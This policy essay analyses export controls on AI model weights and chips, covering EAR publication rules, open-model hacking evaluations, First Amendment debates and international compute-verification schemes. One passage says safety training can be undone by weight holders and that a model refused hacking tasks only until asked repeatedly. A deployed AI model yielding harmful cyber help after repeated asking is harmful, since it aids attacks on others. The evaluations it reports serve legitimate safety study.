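Under section 734.7 of the EAR, unclassified technology or software is *published*, and no longer subject to the rules, once the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further. Posting a file on an open website counts. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, meets this test because its MIT licence lets anyone copy, change and share it. The download page for Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3.1-Pro lists a licence specific to that model, so whether the model counts as published depends on whether the licence restricts sharing.

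Other countries have similar exclusions. The EU and UK lists use Wassenaar's public-domain exclusion, and China's draft catalogue leaves out technology that is already public. A government may therefore control a closed model while an equally capable open one is exempt. ECCN 4E091, the abandoned US entry on weights, made the same distinction.

In June 2026, the day after the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model any company could download and run on its own hardware, according to a July article in Lawfare. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen.

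The exclusion makes sense for most information, since requiring a licence for a library book would burden honest readers and keep nothing secret. But it applies however dangerous the information is, so an open model that could hack into a bank would be as exempt as one that writes poems.

BIS has narrowed the exclusion for published material before. Some published encryption software is still subject to the EAR, and since 2020 the EAR has also covered certain files for making guns when they are posted online in a form that a 3D printer can use directly. Weights resemble those files because a machine runs them and people don't read them. BIS could probably write a similar exception for weights, but it would do little about a file that a Chinese company had already put on the internet.

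### How close are open models to closed ones?

Leading open models were four to seven months behind the frontier on hacking in mid-2026, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a software vulnerability, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. The institute also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this simulation as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. The second result is weaker evidence, because the institute has fewer of these simulations and they include no defenders.

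The open models were also cheaper. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

These figures may understate the current gap in hacking. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps the institute had seen, and neither GLM-5.2 nor V4-Pro had matched them. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, released in July, was still significantly below the newest closed models. CAISI estimated in April that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind on a wider set of abilities.

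Kimi K3.1 Pro has since come very close to the best closed models on some tests. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well a model uses a computer's command line, it scored 65.7%, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. It does less well on broader measures: Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives it 55 points on an index of ten evaluations. The best closed models were 11 to 12 points ahead in early December, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

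A control on closed models may provide several months before similar abilities are available to anyone with enough hardware. That time can be useful if banks, hospitals and software companies use it to fix their systems, but the control is a poor way to keep an ability from a foreign army for years.

### The encryption precedent

In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a munition. A programmer needed a licence from the State Department to send it abroad, and the government regarded posting it online as an export.

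Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper describing it. The State Department refused permission for both, and he sued. The district court held that the First Amendment protected source code as speech. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed in 1999 because cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. It also objected that the licensing rules gave officials wide discretion without a firm deadline or court review.

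The panel did not decide whether object code was speech. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the case ended without a new appeals ruling, so the opinion is not binding.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. The court left the export rules in place and sent the case back to the lower court, partly because the government had just changed the rules.

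That change came in January 2000. By then developers in dozens of other countries offered encryption products, American companies were losing sales, and online shops needed encryption to take card payments. Under the new rules, companies could export most retail products at any strength after one technical review. Programmers could post source code if they told the government where it was. People who publish nonstandard encryption may still have to notify officials by email.

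On its blog, the software security company Corgea compares the controls on Fable and Mythos with this history and argues that the encryption rules stopped only people willing to obey them. The comparison holds on two points, since weights are as easy to copy as any program and foreign developers supply capable alternatives.

The comparison with encryption is weaker because models are harder to make. One good programmer could write an encryption program from a published paper, so controls on American software could not keep the idea from anyone. Training a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro requires a large cluster of accelerators, and few companies can do it. Controlling those companies before release would therefore work better than the encryption rules did, though only against companies the government can reach. Encryption also mainly protects its user, while a model that is good at hacking can help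 its user attack others.

### Do weights say anything to a human reader?

The court rulings protect source code because people can read it. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US civil-liberties group, and Mozilla led a March 2024 comment to the Commerce Department on open models. They warned that courts might find that export controls on publishing weights raise First Amendment problems (CDT, 2024).

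Rozenshtein (2024) disagrees in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code for a small model, but even a skilled engineer who looks at its weights sees only a list of numbers, and has to run the model or analyse it with other software to learn anything. He thinks this makes weights more like object code, which courts have generally not treated as speech.

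Export rules in the 1990s did not cover printed books, so supporters of PGP, an email encryption program, printed its source code, took the books to Europe and scanned more than 6,000 pages. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, by contrast, would fill about 560 million pages at 4 bits per weight and 5,000 characters a page, and a person could not learn anything from reading them.

One answer is that a file can teach people something even if they need tools to study it. Researchers who examine how a model works do get ideas from its weights. Rozenshtein replies with the legal scholar Orin Kerr's argument that a padlock does not become speech just because taking it apart may be the best way to learn how it works. If it did, the First Amendment would protect almost every object and action. He also answers the argument that weights are a kind of scientific data by saying that people mainly use them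 to make a computer do something.

Another Lawfare article argues, to the contrary, that language models have a claim to be treated as pure speech because they come from a vast body of human writing. That argument fits a model's output better than its weights. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* calls the First Amendment objections to a California safety bill "quite weak", though the article's authors disagree about the bill itself.

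Rozenshtein accepts that a ban on weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model at all, and that someone might publish weights as a protest against regulation. Even then, the government could win. In 2001 the Second Circuit treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but still upheld an order against distributing it, because the order was aimed at what the program did.

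### Licensing with free-speech protections

No court has settled whether model weights are speech protected by the First Amendment, and a licensing system that ignored this question might be struck down in its first lawsuit. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections whether or not weights turn out to be speech.

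Courts have already worked out what such protections require in other fields. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court said that a censor must decide within a short, fixed time and, to block a film, must go to court promptly and prove the case there. The rules also need clear standards, so that officials can't refuse permission because they dislike the applicant.

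For weights, such a system might give an agency 30 days to test a model against published limits, such as limits on its ability to break into protected networks. If the model exceeded them, the agency would have to ask a judge to stop the release. If the agency missed the deadline, the developer could publish.

In the US, the Export Control Reform Act exempts most Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decisions from the ordinary procedure for challenging agencies in court. The June letter to Anthropic had no end date.

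The main objection to a fixed deadline is that a release allowed by mistake can't be undone, while one held back by mistake is delayed by a few weeks. Thirty days may also be too short to find out what a new model can do. Congress could allow one extension for models that fail a first test, which would still be much easier to defend in court than an open-ended ban.

### Where could controls still work?

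In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls can then work "only at the right chokepoints", meaning places where a few companies handle something that many people need. The table lists the main possible chokepoints for an open model and how much controls at each could achieve.

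| Chokepoint | What a government could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, before release | Require tests or a licence | Does not bind foreign developers |
| Download site | Order it to remove the file | Other sites and private copies remain |
| Cloud company that runs the model for customers | Require customer checks and monitoring | Misses users with their own servers |
| Chip supplier | Restrict the hardware needed to run it | Small models run on ordinary computers |

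Hardware matters most for the largest models. Even at 4 bits per weight, Kimi K3.1 Pro is too big for a server with eight H200s, which has about 1,100 gigabytes of memory. A server with eight B300s has about 2,300 gigabytes, which is enough. Most people who want to use the model will therefore rent it from a company that has such servers, and that company can watch for abuse.

Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that governments should drop export controls that do not achieve their aims, but agrees that companies providing access are often best placed to detect and stop misuse. Their monitoring has to cover open models too, or a customer whom Anthropic bans can move to a cloud company that hosts an open model such as Kimi.

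*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes two options that US officials have reportedly considered: putting Moonshot on the Entity List and making American hosts of Chinese models liable. The Entity List names foreign parties that need a licence to receive US items. Listing Moonshot could make it harder for the company to get American chips for its next model, but would not by itself stop anyone from downloading the current one. Making hosts liable would affect American users more directly. Software companies signed a letter against such measures.

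### Should governments limit open weights at all?

Open weights have clear practical benefits. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patient records to another company. It can also adapt the model to its own work, and nobody else can change or withdraw its copy later. AISI adds that some safety research, including some of its own, needs access to the weights.

Open models also help small companies compete, because a start-up can build on one without paying a large rival for every request. In June 2026, a letter from Washington cut off two American models in a day, which gave foreign customers another reason to want open ones. An open model protects a customer from that kind of shutdown, though not from every kind of dependence. Sharma compares China's free models to Huawei's telecoms strategy, in which the supplier earns money and influence from the products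 around the free one. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is using its draft export rules to show that it can shut off the supply. It could withhold the next version but could not take back the copies that foreign companies already have.

The argument for limits is that weights can be misused and cannot be recalled. A company with a closed model can block requests, ban users and repair safeguards when someone finds a way around them, but it can't do any of this with a private copy. Training a model to refuse harmful requests helps little, because someone with the weights can often undo that training. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task but complied after being asked again a few times.

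Limits on American releases would also leave other countries to supply open models, at least for now. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open models are Chinese and wants the United States to develop safer ones. An article in Just Security likewise expects limits on American open models to push users toward Chinese ones. This is a strong objection to banning all American releases, but a weaker one to blocking the release of a single American model that is well ahead of every open alternative, since users would have no equivalent to switch to.

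Several writers would decide on releases case by case. Another article in Just Security predicts that export controls on open models will be porous and proposes choosing how to release each model according to its risks. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay from July 2026, supports blocking a release only with extraordinary evidence that other safeguards could not prevent a serious danger in time.

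US policy currently does less than this. An August article in Tech Policy Press criticises the government for leaving open models out of its risk review after a campaign led partly by Nvidia. The article also opposes a ban. Testing an American open model before release would put little burden on the developer if the model is harmless, and a bad result could change what happens only if it came before release. Tests of Chinese models usually have to wait until the weights are public, but defenders can still learn from them what to prepare for.

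### What could export controls do about theft?

Hackers and dishonest employees can also steal closed weights, but theft laws already cover this. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about Google's AI hardware and software. Extra export penalties would probably do little to deter someone who already risks prison, and less to deter a foreign intelligence service.

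Export rules could do more by requiring companies to secure the weights. The Diffusion Rule attached security conditions to some foreign copies, but BIS never enforced the rule. One useful condition would be a cap on outgoing traffic. Copying a 2-terabyte model takes more than 18 days at 10 megabits per second, compared with 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. The slower connection could still carry about 300 thousand-token replies every second, because text takes up little space. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun limiting outgoing traffic in this way. A cap gives security staff time to notice a theft over the network, but it doesn't prevent someone from carrying the weights out on a drive.

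Controls could also discourage people from using a stolen copy. The EAR forbid anyone to buy, store or use an item while knowing that its export broke the rules. If weights needed a licence, a cloud company in Singapore that knowingly hosted stolen ones would risk being penalised and losing its supply of American chips. But now that 4E091 is gone, sending a stolen model to a civilian company abroad may not break any export rule.

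A thief could make enforcement even harder by posting the weights online. Section 734.7 does not clearly require the owner's consent for information to count as published, so later users could argue that the stolen model was no longer subject to the EAR.

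## Could these rules support international governance of compute and weights?

An international agreement on AI training could take its definition of a chip and some shipping records from existing export rules, but it would have to create most of the rest. No government is known to have a complete list of the advanced chips on its territory, and no existing rule provides a way to measure what those chips compute. The rules help even less with model weights, because nobody can count the copies of a file.

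### What would an agreement need?

If the United States and China agreed that nobody would train a model above a certain size without permission, they would need the six things in the table to trust each other.

| Requirement | Chips: what exists | Chips: what is missing | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared definition | TPP, in US and EU rules | Chinese agreement; a customs code | 10^26 operations, in a repealed US entry and a Chinese draft |
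| Declared stocks | Sales and licence records | A full count by owner and place | No practical way to count copies |
| A record of each transfer | Export declarations, import entries, permits | Domestic sales; sharing between governments | China's registration form; no record at the border |
| Inspection | US end-use checks, if the host agrees | A right of entry for foreign inspectors | Possible at the few developers of large models |
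| A check on use | Customer screening and buyers' promises | A measurement of what the chips compute | Logs at companies that host models |
| A consequence for breach | Fines, prison, loss of supply | A penalty for a state that breaks its word | Similar penalties, but no way to recall copies |

The definition of a chip is the easiest part of these rules to reuse in an international agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty written by staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. The treaty measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents of 15,824 TPP each, using essentially the same formula as the US control list. It applies to any cluster with more than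 16 H100-equivalents of speed or memory. A single server with eight B300s exceeds both limits, with a TPP of about 432,000 against a limit of 253,184 and about 2,300 gigabytes of memory against a limit of 1,280.

Declaring stocks is much harder, because export records show what companies shipped, not what a country holds. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch had identified the buildings housing only 15% of the chips. It worked from public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments could do better. Under the MIRI draft, each state would have 120 days to find and declare its clusters, and would update the list every 90 days.

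The draft also requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, even within a country. Customs records cover only goods that cross a border, so they would miss servers trucked from Texas to Ohio, but they would still be useful. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes that inspectors compare a register of chip production with customs and shipping documents. If a factory reported 5,000 accelerators for Brazil and Brazil had no matching import, inspectors would have a discrepancy to investigate. They would have to search through many records of ordinary computers, though, because those share a customs code with AI servers.

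BIS needs the host government's cooperation to carry out end-use checks, so the checks don't work against a government that is hiding chips itself. Arms control treaties address this by having states agree to inspections in advance.

Current checks on use, such as the customer screening that BIS requires for H200 sales to China, identify customers but do not measure their computing. The MIRI draft would add inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. Inspectors could also rerun part of a declared job to check whether it produces the declared result.

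Penalties under export law apply to companies and people. The main threat against a state is to cut off its supply of chips, and that threat weakens as China makes more of its own chips.

The MIRI draft deals with weights mostly by limiting training. It accepts that nobody can stop people from using models that are already public, but it would forbid using more than 10^23 operations to further train a model that predates the agreement. This is sensible because inspectors might find the chips used for training but would almost never find copies of the weights.

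Governments could also cooperate on reviewing models before release. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging Chinese approach in which developers could release basic models freely, frontier models would go through a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. If the United States had a similar review, the two governments could agree on which dangers to test for without tracking any files.

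### Treaties that already work through customs

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sorts chemicals into three schedules by their danger and civilian uses. Schedule 1 contains weapons such as sarin and mustard gas. Member states may send these only to each other, in small amounts, and must normally notify the treaty's inspection body 30 days ahead. Schedule 2 covers ingredients with limited industrial uses, which members may not sell to non-members. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, which goes into plastics. A non-member can buy these with an official end-use certificate.

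The World Customs Organization gave many of the traded chemicals their own HS subheadings in 2017 and 2022. China's dual-use licensing catalogue for 2025 lists each chemical weapon beside a ten-digit customs code, but several kinds of mustard gas share one code, and a listed item needs a licence even if the catalogue gives no code for it. Officers use the code to decide which shipments to look at, but whether the rule applies depends on the chemical itself. Countries could treat AI servers the same way, with a national code for machines that contain a chip above a given TPP.

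The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, offers a method of accounting. Each country reports the gases it makes, imports and exports every year, and its consumption follows from a sum:

consumption = production + imports − exports

Members also license imports and exports of these gases. They may not trade them with non-members, which gave reluctant states a reason to join. Since 2022 the HS has had a separate heading, 38.27, for many mixtures of the gases. A chip treaty could use a similar sum to work out how many accelerators each country should have, starting from last year's stock and subtracting the chips that inspectors saw destroyed.

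Smuggling began soon after the ozone limits took effect. In the 1990s, smugglers brought thousands of tonnes of banned refrigerants into the United States, some falsely labelled as recycled gas, which was legal. In 2018, scientists testing the air reported that emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries reported almost no production. Later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China. Illegal computing leaves no trace in the atmosphere, so a chip treaty would have to rely on weaker signs such as heat and electricity use.

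Nuclear trade has the closest link between a sale and an inspection. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a member may supply nuclear material or specially designed equipment to a country without nuclear weapons only if the material is under safeguards, the inspection system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Supplier countries keep a "trigger list" of goods subject to this condition. The MIRI draft treats the IAEA as a precedent for monitoring data centres because the agency covers more than 700 declared facilities with inspectors, over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals. But the system failed to stop India, Pakistan and Israel from building nuclear weapons outside the treaty, or North Korea from leaving it and then testing one.

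BIS applies a small version of this condition in its approval programme for foreign data centres, which must keep inventory logs in return for easier access to chips. But the logs go to one government, which allows sales to some countries and blocks them to others. An international agency for chips, similar to the IAEA, would need staff and rules that the Chinese government also accepted.

### How far do chips resemble chemicals and uranium?

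Chips are in some ways easier to control than the goods in these treaties. A few companies, such as TSMC and ASML, control the main steps of production, and only three companies make high-bandwidth memory. By contrast, thousands of plants worldwide make or use the chemicals on the weapons schedules. Chips also come in whole units with serial numbers, while an inspector at a nuclear plant has to estimate how much plutonium is dissolved in a tank.

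The differences matter more for how long an agreement could last. A customs code for phosgene never goes out of date, because the molecule doesn't change. Companies replace AI chips with much faster ones every few years, so a threshold that separates AI servers from ordinary computers in 2026 may not do so in 2030. But replacement also helps inspectors, because hidden chips become less competitive as they age.

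Phosgene, like AI chips, is in demand for civilian uses, such as making plastic. Making plastic converts the phosgene into a product that inspectors can look for, but a data centre can switch from translating documents to training a forbidden model without any visible change.

Remote use has no equivalent in the older treaties, because goods such as chemicals can't be used from another continent. A country that refused to join a chip treaty could still rent chips remotely from a member. The MIRI draft would allow this at first, since the rented chips would be under inspection, and suggests that members could later ban it.

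### Proposals for chip registers and limits on training

The early proposals drew on nuclear arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists the ways a state could get secret chips. A declared factory could underreport its output or use undeclared machines, a hidden factory could make the chips, or someone could take them from a data centre, a truck or a plant meant to destroy them. In the same year Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they are working on, so that inspectors could check whether the fingerprints match the developer's declared training run. *OHGOOD*, a proposal on an internet forum, would have an international non-profit keep a register of AI chips and their owners.

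*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a *chain of custody*, a record of everyone who has held a chip, with random audits. If a reseller bought 1,000 accelerators and could account for only 960, it would be responsible for the missing 40. This would give resellers a reason to check their customers, a reason few of them had in the smuggling cases of 2023 to 2025.

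*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* comes closest to describing a treaty on export controls. In one of its options, members would share a list of restricted countries, and exporting AI chips to those countries would require a licence from an international authority. The paper warns that this arrangement would be hard to protect against a member that later decided to break it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of that work starts with a low-tech method in which inspectors visit data centres and count the chips, as inspectors counted missiles under the START nuclear treaty.

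In a 2024 report for RAND, an American policy institute, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues examined security features that might let a chip qualify for an exemption from the 3A090 and 4A090 controls. In 2025, Mauricio Baker and colleagues, also at RAND, proposed six layers of checks, including features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers, so that the system would still work if one layer failed. Much of this equipment does not exist yet. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop features that would resist a capable state, plus the time to install them.

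Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including the MIRI draft and the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025). Seven include a register of chip locations, but only three include export controls on AI chips. This suggests that many researchers see export controls as a separate policy rather than part of verification.

The comparison divides enforcement into three tasks: stopping known chips from being used to break the rules, bringing new chips into the system, and finding hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the permitted cluster size shrinks. They are probably right, because inspectors can shut down a data centre they know about.

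Four of the eight proposals would prohibit training above a set number of operations. MIRI's limit is the strictest, at 10^24, with monitoring from 10^22. Al Ramiah and colleagues chose 10^25. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, both set the limit at 10^27 and would require licences from 10^25.

### What if one chip in a hundred goes missing?

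Suppose factories make five million advanced chips a year and 1% of them disappear. If each of the 50,000 missing chips performs 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of an H100 at 16 bits, and reaches 40% of that in practice, then in 100 days they perform:

50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 seconds ≈ 1.7 × 10^26 operations

An accounting system that loses track of 1% of chips a year would therefore allow a secret training run well above 10^26 operations. The table shows how many chips a cheat would need to reach each limit in 100 days. The calculation uses a power draw of about one kilowatt per chip, including cooling, in line with Koopmanschap and Barten's figures.

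| Limit in operations | Where it appears | Chips needed | Share of one year's production | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues | 290 | 0.006% | 0.3 MW |
| 10^25 | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 2,900 | 0.06% | 3 MW |
| 10^26 | US entry 4E091 and China's draft, for exports of weights | 29,000 | 0.6% | 29 MW |
| 10^27 | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 290,000 | 6% | 290 MW |

To rule out a 100-day training run of 10^26 operations, the system could lose track of no more than about 0.6% of a year's chips. A violator who trained for a full year would need only 8,000 chips, or 0.16%. Losses also add up, so a system that lost track of 0.3% every year would pass the 100-day limit in two years. Present controls are far less accurate than this. The median estimate of chips smuggled into China in 2024 is 140,000, nearly five times the 29,000 in the table, although those chips went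 to many different buyers.

Existing chips are a bigger problem than new production. Koopmanschap and Barten think that around a million might remain unaccounted for even after a more thorough search. If one owner had them all in one place, they could perform 10^26 operations in about three days. One owner is very unlikely to have them all, but at the same rate per chip, 29,000 of them, less than 3%, could perform as many operations in about 100 days.

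Random audits can find losses of this size with little work. If 0.6% of the chips on a register are missing, a random sample of about 500 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. At the MIRI limit of 0.006%, the sample would need to be about 50,000. Honest mistakes make this harder. If clerks mistype 1% of serial numbers, an inspector who checks 500 chips will find about five errors and learn little from them.

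Another gap is that owners could falsely report working chips as broken. At the replacement rate of 0.45% a year that one study found, owners of 20.2 million chips would report about 91,000 as broken every year. An owner could hide 29,000 working chips among them. The MIRI draft therefore treats a broken chip as working until an inspector certifies its destruction.

Audits of the register also can't find chips that were never entered in it. Inspectors can check for underreporting by comparing a factory's reported output with its purchases. Each B300 uses eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so a factory that packaged a million B300s should have received at least eight million stacks. This comparison is practical because only three companies make the memory.

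The IAEA has a similar problem with large plants that extract plutonium from used fuel. At a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1% leaves 80 kilograms uncertain, ten times the amount the agency treats as enough for a bomb. The agency makes up for this with cameras and seals. Chip inspectors would start with better data because they can count chips exactly.

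They could also use satellites, at least to enforce a limit of 10^26. Data centres above about 10 megawatts have large cooling equipment that stands out in satellite images. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above that size and missed the four smaller ones. A cheat with 29,000 chips could split them among thirty small sites, but would then have to train over slower links. A cluster of 290 chips would fit in three shipping containers, and finding it would depend almost entirely on the accounts.

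### Does it matter that both countries wrote down 10^26?

The US government first used the threshold of 10^26 operations in an October 2023 executive order, which required developers to report training runs above it. BIS then adopted the threshold for its entry on closed weights because it considered training compute a reasonable proxy for a model's performance, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

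Beijing probably borrowed the number for its draft catalogue. In May 2025, a Chinese Commerce Ministry site posted a translated summary of the Diffusion Rule. The research institute CCID wrote the summary and hoped it would help the relevant government departments.

The shared figure of 10^26 makes a limit on training only slightly easier to negotiate. BIS has repealed its entry, and the Chinese catalogue is still a draft. Both texts use the figure to decide which exports need a licence, while a limit on training would restrict what each country does at home. The two sides would also have to agree on what to count, such as whether to include abandoned test runs or the running of one model to produce training data for another.

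Critics of compute limits can point to DeepSeek's V3, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train. A limit of 10^26 would not have covered this model, while MIRI's limit would have banned it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that, as methods improve, the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in a little over four years. Some advances come in larger jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gave a sevenfold saving by itself. Models can also give better answers by computing for longer after training, and a training limit does not count that compute.

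MIRI proposes restricting research into better methods as well. Export law would help little with this because it exempts published research. Many people who support limits on chips would also oppose restricting research.

Supporters of compute limits reply that before training a model, a developer can estimate its training compute, but nobody can reliably predict what it will be able to do. That is a good argument for using compute to decide which training runs to inspect, but a weaker one for a fixed ban, because negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit to cover the same abilities. Each tenfold cut would require the accounts to be ten times as accurate.

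### Can controls against a rival become a bargain with it?

The main objection to building on export controls is that the United States designed them to hold China back, so Beijing has little reason to help enforce them. American officials and campaigners state this purpose openly. CAIS Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* quotes the Trump administration's AI plan on denying chips to adversaries, and compares selling chips to China with selling it F-35 fighter jets.

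The controls also make it risky to declare hardware honestly. A Chinese company that declared 5,000 smuggled H100s would be giving evidence to US prosecutors. An agreement would therefore need an amnesty for illegally bought hardware, and Congress might object. In the meantime, the controls encourage China to build its own chip industry, which will make the supply chain harder to monitor.

Defenders can reply that the controls have produced rules and experience that an agreement would need. Before 2022 there was no official measure of an AI chip, and few officials had experience tracing one. Now BIS, the EU and Malaysia have rules on AI chips, with staff who apply them, and China's Commerce Ministry has a registration system for exports of AI technology.

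Some US rules depend on national totals. Applying the cap on H200 exports to China, which CNAS (2026) estimates would allow up to 850,000 chips, requires counting how many H200s US customers have received. However, the data covers mostly American designs, and only Beijing could supply comparable figures for Huawei.

Earlier export controls offer some evidence for both sides. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which Russia helped found, adopted much of CoCom's Cold War list of dual-use goods. So technical definitions can outlast the rivalry that produced them, although Russia's vetoes since 2022 show that a shared list doesn't guarantee cooperation.

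The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a more hopeful case. The United States and the Soviet Union helped set it up in the 1970s, after India's first nuclear test, because both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. The United States and China might likewise agree to keep dangerous models from criminals and terrorists before they agree to limit themselves.

The United States and China have already bargained over export controls once. On 29 September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half-owned by blacklisted firms, and China announced new controls of its own ten days later, according to Cui's *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*. On 30 October, Trump and Xi met in South Korea and reached a deal. China agreed to "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths, according to the White House's *President Donald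 J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). The United States delayed its ownership rule for a year (Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*).

The deal shows that the governments will trade controls for other benefits. But each side gave up or paused a restriction of its own, a step it can easily reverse. An agreement on compute would require each side to accept new duties and let the other verify its compliance.

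Talks on AI have since moved forward separately from the chip rules. In September 2026 the US and China set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, though the Treasury Secretary said this has "nothing to do with competition", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The US rule on rented computing power came out in the same week. CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* describes a joint Board of Trade that deals with non-sensitive goods and appears to exclude chips, AI and export controls.

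The objection is therefore right about motives and trust, but it doesn't show that the definitions and records are useless. Both governments could use them for a different purpose if they wanted to. MIRI's draft suggests starting with measures that build confidence. One simple measure would follow the ozone treaty, with each country reporting every year how many accelerators it made, imported and exported. This wouldn't require foreign inspectors to enter data centres, and each side could check part of the other's figures against its own trade records.
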